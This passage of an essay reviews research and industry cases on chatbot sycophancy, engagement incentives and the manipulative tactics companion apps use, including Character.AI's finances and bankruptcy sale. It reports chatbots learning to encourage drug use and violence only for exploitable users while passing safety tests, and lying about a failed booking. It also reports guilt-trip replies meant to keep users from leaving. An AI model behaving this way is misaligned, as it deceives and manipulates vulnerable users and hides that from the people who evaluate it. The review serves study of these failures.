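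For each value, the team then trained one small model on instructions that emphasised it and another on instructions that emphasised its opposite. Across 20 values, the models trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained on its opposite, and for supportiveness the difference was almost 6 points. The team had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 random values gave mixed results. Still, a developer could make a chatbot more sycophantic by training it to be supportive, even with no engagement data and no commercial motive.

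### Training on simulated users

The most alarming results come from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. After a chatbot had talked to many of these users, the researchers trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

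In the therapy-talk setting, a simulated user describes a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and wants support for giving in. The chatbot, a safety-trained model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, almost always gave appropriate advice at first. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence.

Not all real users would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement, so the researchers had only some of the simulated users, called "gameable", do so. The rest rewarded sound advice. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot therapist and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else properly. It still did so when the notes no longer described these users as gullible,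 because it used other cues.

That result gives less reason to expect that a sensible majority of users will keep a chatbot honest. The harmful behaviour is also hard to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users. An auditor who tested the chatbot with a hundred randomly chosen users would expect only two of them to get the harmful treatment.

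Safeguards did not work reliably. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of it. In the therapy-talk setting, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This filter often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot had to book travel with a faulty tool. Instead of lying that the booking had gone through, as it did without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip, which is harder to catch.

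The main reason for caution is that the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment cannot show that lonely people reward flattery, the second link in the hypothesis. It shows what training does if some users reward harmful replies and the chatbot can recognise those users. Williams and colleagues accept that their feedback is unrealistic for most people, but argue that a small minority is enough to produce the effect. That is a reasonable reply, though users who are "gullible or overdependent" are not necessarily lonely.

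The experiments also differed from real life in other important ways. The therapy-talk conversations lasted a single exchange, so no relationship could develop. In most settings, including this one, the same model served as both the chatbot and the simulated user, which may have made the user unusually easy to please. But models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became harmful, which makes this explanation less likely. Feedback was also far more plentiful than it would be in practice. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of the Meta assistant's messages received a heart, so a product with hundreds of millions of users might collect enough reactions from a tiny group to learn that group's habits, but a small app might not.

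There is some evidence that models respond to who the user is even without this kind of training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. This matters for companion chatbots because remembering the user is one of their main attractions. However, the profiles were neat summaries of invented people, and a real app's memory is likely to be messier.

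### Does training for warmth cause sycophancy?

A companion company might train its chatbot to be kind instead of using engagement data. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this training changes. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Finally, they asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, all of which had known answers.

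The warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Happiness and anger made no clear difference, and the gap narrowed when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot.

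Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

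Warmth in the experiment includes more than tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions for rewriting replies, which told GPT-4o to preserve every fact but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. A model trained on thousands of such replies may learn to always validate the user, even when the user is wrong. This would explain the results without implying that a kind tone is incompatible with an accurate answer. The test questions were also mostly factual, with a line such as "I'm feeling down" added, so they provide only indirect evidence about conversations on friends and family.

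Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, challenged the conclusion with a different control. They trained three models on about 16,000 conversations from the same source, either rewritten to be warmer or left unchanged. The unchanged conversations did at least as much damage as the warm ones. On a test of honesty under pressure, for instance, the Llama model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.42 after warm training and to 0.34 after training on the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between the long, casual chats used in training and the short factual questions in the tests.

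They also found that when they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions, honesty improved and sycophancy fell slightly, though medical reasoning usually got worse.

This objection is serious, but it does not overturn the original finding. The three models Shi and colleagues tested had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The cold-style control in Ibrahim and colleagues' study used larger models, and the only model in that study to lose general knowledge after warmth training was the smallest. Almost any extra training may make small models worse, while warmth training in particular may harm larger ones. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test was also poorly suited to detecting harm from warmth, because their models already sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time before the extra training, which left almost no room for an increase.

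However, another of their experiments suggests that warmth does matter. They built a second set of training data that matched the test questions better, and compared uniformly warm replies with replies whose tone suited the topic, such as firm ones for users who were wrong. All three models scored lower for honesty under pressure after the uniformly warm training. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. Warmth does not explain all the damage, but using it in every reply still seems to reduce honesty somewhat.

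*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested agreeable and disagreeable personas on 13 small and mid-sized open models. The agreeable persona made some models much more sycophantic, but it had little effect on others or made them less sycophantic.

The problem persists in more recent models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing for a preferred answer. The models gave in or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of the scenarios, most often when the topic was family and friends. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them. The researchers deliberately chose difficult scenarios, so these rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour.

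Pulipaka and colleagues scored coldness separately from sycophancy. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64% to 7%, but raised its rate of failing to acknowledge the user's feelings properly from 5.5% to 42%. A longer prompt that asked for both honesty and proportionate warmth cut sycophancy by about half or more on the four models that received it, without making their replies colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well on other conversations.

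## What company finances and product changes reveal about incentives

Chai and Meta both trained chatbots to be more engaging, but engagement does not automatically make money. The company pays for the computing time behind every reply, even when the user pays nothing, so how much it gains from longer conversations depends on how it charges.

### What an extra hour of chat is worth

Before staff and other overheads, a company's monthly profit from one user is

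$$\text{fee} + \text{hours} \times (\text{advertising income per hour} - \text{computing cost per hour})$$

For a subscriber who sees no advertisements, longer chats pay only if they make that person less likely to cancel. Over the whole time a subscriber stays, the company can expect to earn

$$\frac{\text{monthly fee} - \text{monthly computing cost}}{\text{share of subscribers who cancel each month}}$$

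A hypothetical app charges $10 a month, spends $1 a month on computing per subscriber and loses 10% of its subscribers each month, so each subscriber is worth $90 on average. If a more flattering chatbot doubled the time people spent chatting, computing would cost $2 per subscriber, and the company would gain only if cancellations fell below 8.9% a month. Chai's reward model for avoiding rejected replies would suit such a company well, because it raised retention much more than it raised conversation length.

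A company that shows advertisements profits from longer chats if the advertisements earn more per hour than the computing costs. Selling extra messages through in-app purchases can also make longer chats profitable. A company that sells virtual gifts or pictures earns money when a user buys one, but still pays for computing during the rest of the chat.

Free chat can also lead people to upgrade. Character.AI lets people chat for free and charges $9.99 a month for a premium plan. According to a court petition by the Pennsylvania Department of State, the plan offers priority access, shorter delays and no waiting rooms. Those benefits matter mainly to people who chat enough to run into the delays. *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, describes the strategy as converting the heaviest users into subscribers. Replika relies more on subscriptions,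 so it earns more from each user but attracts fewer of them.

A young company may also depend on investors more than on customers. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that investors put $150 million into Character.AI in 2023, valuing it at $1 billion. In January 2024 its subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million a month, so the valuation was nearly 140 times annual subscription revenue. That August, Google hired the founders and licensed the company's technology in a deal that press reports put at $2.7 billion. Early shareholders did well even though the company had yet to make a profit. But Google wanted the engineers and their models, so the deal is weak evidence of what users' attachment is worth.

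### Character.AI's accounts

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a sworn declaration about its finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes the declaration in detail. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats further figures on computing costs from the technology news site 404 Media.

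| Monthly amount | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs | $13.8m in 2024, $10m in 2025 | $7.0m on average, January to August |
| Subscription revenue | $0.6m in January 2024 | $2.8m in August |
| Advertising revenue | $0.5m in July 2025 | $2.5m in August |

Total monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026, less than the company's average monthly computing bill, even before staff and legal costs. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

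Few users paid. At $9.99 each, $2.8 million is about 280,000 full-price subscriptions, or roughly 2% of the app's 12 million monthly users. Subscriptions and advertising account for essentially all of the $5.3 million, so the in-app purchases that the company introduced in early 2026 must have brought in very little, unless it counted them as subscriptions.

PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put the company's annual revenue at about $30 million in mid-2025. Revenue roughly doubled over the following year, and most of the increase came from advertising, so the company's income depended increasingly on how long people spent in the app. But advertisements earned only about 36 cents for each dollar spent on computing, so an extra hour of free chat probably still lost money, unless spare computing capacity made it unusually cheap.

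Adams wrote that the company had saved money by moving to cheaper processors and adapting openly available models instead of building its own. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* describes tighter limits on free use, advertisements throughout the app, stricter filters and the replacement of popular models with a set called Pipsqueak 2. Users complained in hundreds of posts on the app's Reddit forum, including one titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". Limiting the product in this way makes sense when most messages lose money, but a company trying only to maximise engagement would not have done it.

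The remaining users may have been unusually devoted. In 2025 an earlier chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said users spent an average of 80 minutes a day on the app, which had 20 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Adams's declaration lists 12 million monthly users and an average of 120 minutes a day. If the company measured both averages the same way, it lost 40% of its users but only about 10% of total usage time, as would happen if casual users left and heavy ones stayed. But Rijo points out that the declaration gives no date for its figures, so they may not describe the app after its main changes.

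People do pay for companionship elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps earned $150 million from phone users in the first quarter of 2026, over 12 times what they earned in the first quarter of 2023. Character.AI therefore failed more because of its costs, small share of paying users and legal troubles than because of a lack of demand.

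### The auction and the users' chats

Character.ai's banker contacted 28 potential buyers and got one offer, which was unusable (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The banker said lawsuits and regulation had put bidders off. Harm to users can therefore reduce a company's value, though in this case it did so only years after the app had built its audience.

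Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property, but not the app. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, opened the bidding for the app at $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with $24.7 million in cash and other consideration that brought the total above $32 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business…* (2026). That is less than $3 per monthly user. As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed approval from Judge Brendan Shannon, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

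The sale would also transfer users' conversations. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the original deal depended on a court order allowing the transfer without asking users for consent again. Federal officials and 39 states had already requested an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

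In November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's plan to auction user chats. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them in minors' names. It included the chats, IP addresses, location data and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The attorneys general argued that Character.AI had promised not to sell this information, that state law protected sensitive chats and those written by minors, and that nothing in the terms stopped the buyer from reselling the chats.

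The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would run the platform and was not a data buyer. It said user information would move with the app so people could keep their characters and chat histories, but no accounts or data of under-18 users would transfer. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 16, which the states also wanted to protect.

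Chat histories are valuable even to a buyer who never resells them. A character that can draw on two years of conversation is hard to replace with a rival's. The histories also show when users stopped replying, which is the kind of data Chai used to train its reward models. The states' concern about how the new owner could use the data is reasonable, even though the owner may have no such plans.

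### Ending open-ended chat for teenagers

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit before a full ban from 25 November, according to Sacra. It also introduced age checks. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these "extraordinary steps". Teenagers could still use other features, including a new format for interactive stories.

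The ban is some evidence against the view that companies always put engagement first. Anand told TechCrunch at the time that he expected some teenagers to leave. But families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and regulators were investigating it, so the ban may have been the cheaper option. Teenagers may also have brought in little money, because they made up about a tenth of the app's American accounts by declared age, few of them can easily buy a subscription, and free chats cost more than they earned. The main commercial loss was probably future adult customers.

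The fall in monthly users cannot be attributed to the ban alone, because the company also introduced advertisements, age checks and unpopular new models. The size of the fall also does not show what happened to the teenagers who left. Some may have spent more time with friends, and others may have moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika went through a similar change in 2023, but the users who lost features were adults who had paid for them. Reuters reported that Replika had about 250,000 paying subscribers at the time. The annual plan cost about $70 and let users make the chatbot a romantic partner. The company had also advertised erotic role-play and suggestive pictures.

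In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Around the same time, users everywhere found that their companions had begun to deflect sexual advances, often by changing the subject. The company had not announced the change in advance. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said she had never intended the app for erotic use and denied that the Italian order had prompted the change.

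Many users said that their companion had become cold or lost its personality, and some described the change as a bereavement. Moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In a later paper on the update, De Freitas and colleagues found that users who felt the chatbot was no longer the same individual were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. Losing one feature therefore hurt partly because users felt that the whole companion had been replaced.

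In late March, Kuyda let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. She wrote that the only way to make up for their loss was to give them back their partners as they had been. New users could not switch to the earlier version, and the company soon launched a separate app for romance.

Replika may have restored the feature for existing users to keep them from cancelling. It may also have sincerely wanted to repair the harm it had caused. Its decision to withhold the feature from new users, who might also have paid for it, suggests that revenue was not its only concern, although it also had to satisfy regulators and app stores.

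The episode is also weak evidence about sycophancy in particular, because users lost sex and romance along with reassurance. Sudden rejection by a companion would hurt even users who had never wanted flattery.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case involves ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that carried no advertising at the time. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and users soon began posting examples of absurd praise. In one widely shared exchange, ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and suggested investing $30,000 in it. On the night of 27 April OpenAI added instructions to curb the behaviour, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

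OpenAI published two post-mortems on the update. In the first, on 29 April, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, on 2 May, it said that it had combined several changes that each looked useful on their own, including better use of memory, newer data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It did not publish a test of the update without the clicks, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

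Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests went well, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their unease. The company launched the update based on the favourable results and later called that the wrong decision.

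Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that OpenAI staff had compared several candidate versions of ChatGPT internally. Users given the one called HH were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for the model's personality thought it flattered users too much and was too eager to keep conversations going.

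OpenAI chose a sycophantic model over the objections of people whose job was to judge its behaviour, partly because the model did well on a measure of retention. This is the strongest evidence in these episodes that companies optimise for what users reward. OpenAI did not need advertising revenue to have a motive for this choice. A company that charges a flat fee gains more from keeping subscribers than from lengthening their sessions, and the measure OpenAI used, daily return visits, is closer to retention than to session length.

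### Protests and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The company said that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in its tests, and acknowledged that such reductions can lower user satisfaction. Many people protested. Some had lost a tool that suited their work or fiction, while others wrote as though a friend had died. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question".

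The protest shows that some users preferred the older model's warmth strongly enough to complain about a more capable replacement. But they had been using a later, less effusive version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI withdrew in April, so their protest is not direct evidence that people want the most flattering chatbot available.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates its appeal, because people had to pay for access and select the model manually. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them petitioned unsuccessfully to keep it. Four days before the removal, OpenAI had begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which gives the company a new reason to value time spent on the free service.

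### Demand and intent

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an August 2025 interview that some users had asked for the more flattering ChatGPT back because nobody in their lives had ever supported them. These requests fit the hypothesis about lonely users. But Altman was describing a few memorable messages, and OpenAI has not published figures on whether lonely people were more likely than others to return to the flattering model.

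The user tests before the April update are better evidence of demand than any of the protests because they tracked which version people returned to. Protests are less reliable because the angriest users post the most, and people often resent losing something they would never have sought out. However, the tests compared whole models, so something other than flattery could have brought people back. They support the claim that users in general reward a more affirming chatbot, but not that lonely users do so more.

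OpenAI's intentions are harder to establish. In August 2025 the company said it cared less about how long people spent on ChatGPT than about whether they got what they came for. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. But someone who finds ChatGPT useful and someone who cannot cope without it may both return every day. A company that selects models by this measure can make users more dependent without intending to or noticing.

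Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. According to The New York Times, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A manager could pursue that goal by improving the product or by making it more ingratiating, and the memo as reported does not show that anyone chose the latter.

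Character.AI's bankruptcy declaration is even less informative about intent. Adams was a senior managing director at the company's proposed financial adviser, and he wrote the declaration to support the company's requests to the court. He had no reason to explain how earlier managers had designed the characters or what they knew about the effects. Proving that a company intended users to become dependent would require records of its design decisions. For example, the records might show that the company tested a feature, found that it left users distressed or isolated, and kept it because those users stayed.

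## Audits and conversation logs from deployed chatbots

Outsiders seldom see a company's design records, but anyone can open an app and note how it responds. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how apps respond when a user says goodbye. That is when a company that wants longer sessions has the most to gain from a well-chosen message.

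### How six apps respond to a goodbye

A chatbot can respond to a user's departure only if the user announces it. To measure how often this happens, the team searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion, and 11.8% of 2,198 with a companion built for an earlier experiment. The rate passed 50% in very long conversations. Some of that rise occurs because a longer text gives the search more chances to find a match, but it still suggests that the most engaged users are the most likely to give a chatbot a chance to keep them from leaving.

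For the main audit, the team had GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps. After four rounds of messages, the team sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app, each from a new account or a fresh conversation. Two team members coded every reply and agreed almost perfectly.

PolyBuzz had the highest share of replies judged manipulative, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The average for these five apps was 37.4%. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas called that average much larger than the team had anticipated. The sixth app, Flourish, sent no manipulative replies.

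The coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, in 34% of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user for an answer (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%) or described holding the user back (13%). Another 3% ignored the goodbye and continued the conversation. Some replies used more than one tactic.

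"You're leaving already?" counts as manipulative under this scheme, although a human friend might say it. But even if every reply suggesting that the user was leaving too soon is excluded, a quarter of the five apps' replies used some other tactic. A possessive line may also come from the personality someone wrote for a character, especially on an app with a large character library. That explanation does not apply to Replika, which offers a single companion designed by the company.

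Chai's low rate does not fit well with the theory that optimising for engagement produces guilt trips. Under the labelling rule Chai described in 2023, a reply to a goodbye earned a reward only if the user stayed, so training should have favoured these tactics. The company may have changed its methods since then, or its models may rarely have drafted such replies. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know whether the behaviour came from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training.

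Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. It is a public benefit corporation focused on mental health, and it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium add-ons at the time. Because it is the only example, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

### Staying longer, and why

To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then had to send a farewell, and Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. After that, participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

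| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

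All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages and is so high in large part because the baseline was close to zero. The most effective tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer. It also almost requires a reply, because people can't find out what the "one more thing" is without one.

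The hint kept people chatting by making them curious. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. With the other tactics, anger helped explain why people sent more messages but not why they stayed longer, probably because they sent a quick retort and left. The team also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied. Three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Some offered to come back later, even after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm. This resembles the politeness towards computers that Reeves and Nass reported.

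Guilt did not explain any of the extra engagement. But participants had chatted with Jessie for only 15 minutes, so the experiment does not test De Freitas's prediction that guilt appeals work on people who are already attached. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. This shows that the hint works without an established relationship, but months of nightly conversation might still strengthen the other tactics.

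The clingy and coercive replies made participants much more inclined to quit, to warn others about the app and to think its maker deserved to be sued. After the experiment with Jessie, participants on Reddit called the chatbot "clingy" and "whiny", and one compared it to an abusive former partner. The hint about "one more thing" did not significantly affect any of these ratings, though people recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. However, the neutral reply in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may itself have put people off and hidden a mild backlash against the hint.

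If people act on these intentions, a company that depends on subscriptions has good reason to remove the needy lines and keep the cliffhangers. Users would then still face the tactic that kept them chatting longest, and a test for sycophancy would not detect it.

### How chatbots respond to distress

A scripted goodbye after four exchanges cannot show how a chatbot treats someone in trouble. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, examined 145 conversations that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. They added 386 from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. A language model labelled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it expressed, if any, and each reply by the kind of response. From these labels the team estimated

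$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

the probability that a chatbot gives response type $a$ to a message of type $s$. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers which rewards would explain a system's behaviour. In aggregate, its estimates predicted replies about as well as simple counts did.

When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave practical help 30 percentage points more often than Replika, which mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI validated users' feelings 11 points more often than GPT-4.1. The three products did not differ significantly in how often they agreed when users stated an important belief, where sycophancy should be easiest to see. Users rarely stated such beliefs, so the study could have missed a real difference.

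Replika's questions may keep users engaged, help them with their problems, or do both. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), an audit with simulated users, found that Replika expressed curiosity more often than any other emotion and suggested that this curiosity keeps people engaged. Chu and colleagues consider follow-up questions good for distressed users because such questions may help people work through a problem instead of brooding on it. Counting the questions cannot show which effect is larger.

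The probability that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question after a message about inner distress fell by about 8 points a week, while the model increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere. Chu and colleagues criticise this as disengagement. It is also the opposite of what one would expect from a chatbot encouraging dependence.

The study is one of the few to examine whether chatbots treat lonely people differently. The team grouped users by a combined measure of depression, anxiety and loneliness. When high-scoring Replika users expressed inner distress, the chatbot agreed with their beliefs 13 points less often than it did with low-scoring users. This is only weak evidence against the idea that companion apps single out lonely people for flattery, because the groups were small, the donors chose which conversations to share, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory.

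### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Companies can study their own logs on a much larger scale. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked for signs of emotional use in more than 3 million conversations. A language model, rather than the researchers, read each conversation and answered up to 25 questions about it, such as whether the user sought emotional support or the chatbot used a pet name. The model started with five broad questions about loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence, and answered each of the 20 narrower questions only if a related broad one got a "yes".

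The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text. The researchers classed anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day as a heavy user and followed their conversations from then on. They compared these heavy users with a random sample of voice users.

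About 6,000 of the heavy users held most of their conversations in English. For most cues, the majority of these users showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations or not at all. Only the top tenth showed cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Everyone in this group had been selected for heavy use, and the comparison group showed even fewer cues.

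Phang and colleagues also fitted a trend line for each heavy user with at least 14 days of use. Most trends were flat or falling, but a few people became steadily more emotional. So heavy use does not usually escalate, at least over a few months. However, people qualified as heavy users by having an unusually busy day, so some later decline was likely whatever the chatbot did.

To protect privacy, the researchers kept only the labels. When someone's emotional use rose, they could not read the conversations to learn whether the person had been bereaved or the chatbot had become more affectionate. They also lacked basic facts about users, such as gender. The team could match labels to survey answers for about 400 heavy users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support, which suggests that the labels reflect real differences between users.

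The questions covered emotional cues such as pet names and professed desires. The study's results do not show how often ChatGPT agreed with people when it should not have. A four-week trial run alongside the log analysis is better suited to testing cause and effect.

### Sycophancy in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, as emotional. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. These low rates are weak evidence about companion apps, because many people use Claude for work and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic role-play. Longer conversations that began with requests for counselling or coaching sometimes turned into companionship.

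In that study Claude resisted or refused something in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. Most users in the rest may have given it nothing to object to, so the low rate doesn't show that it was sycophantic. Users' language became slightly more positive over a conversation, which Anthropic found reassuring. But people tend to open with a problem and finish with thanks, and flattery could lift their mood just as well as good advice.

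A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measured sycophancy directly, using conversations with about 639,000 users in March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of these conversations, the user asked what to do about something in their own life. A version of Claude graded the replies on whether the chatbot pushed back when necessary, held its position under pressure and kept its praise proportionate.

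The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. A common failure was to agree that someone else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, as in the flattering reply about Mira. Another was to help users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

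Anthropic attributes part of the higher rate of sycophancy on relationships to pressure from users. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people objected to what it had told them, compared with 9% of the rest, and people objected in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. But if the 18% and 9% rates held for every topic, the extra objections would raise sycophancy on relationships by only about half a percentage point. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the one-sided stories people tell about their partners and friends.

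Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for more serious failures, meaning replies that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The usual mechanism was sycophantic validation, such as agreeing that strangers were conspiring against the user. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms.

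Users often drove these exchanges by asking for reassurance and building on it when they received it. Rated conversations with at least moderate potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than the average rated conversation. This supports the claim that users reward affirmation, with evidence from real conversations rather than a laboratory. However, the ratings came from users who chose to leave them, and those users were not necessarily lonely.

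Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for harm was more common in conversations where the user seemed vulnerable or strongly attached to Claude. They counted social isolation as a vulnerability, along with illness, bereavement and acute crises. People in crisis may ask harder questions and be easier to sway, so the pattern does not show that Claude flatters isolated people more.

### Where the transcript ends

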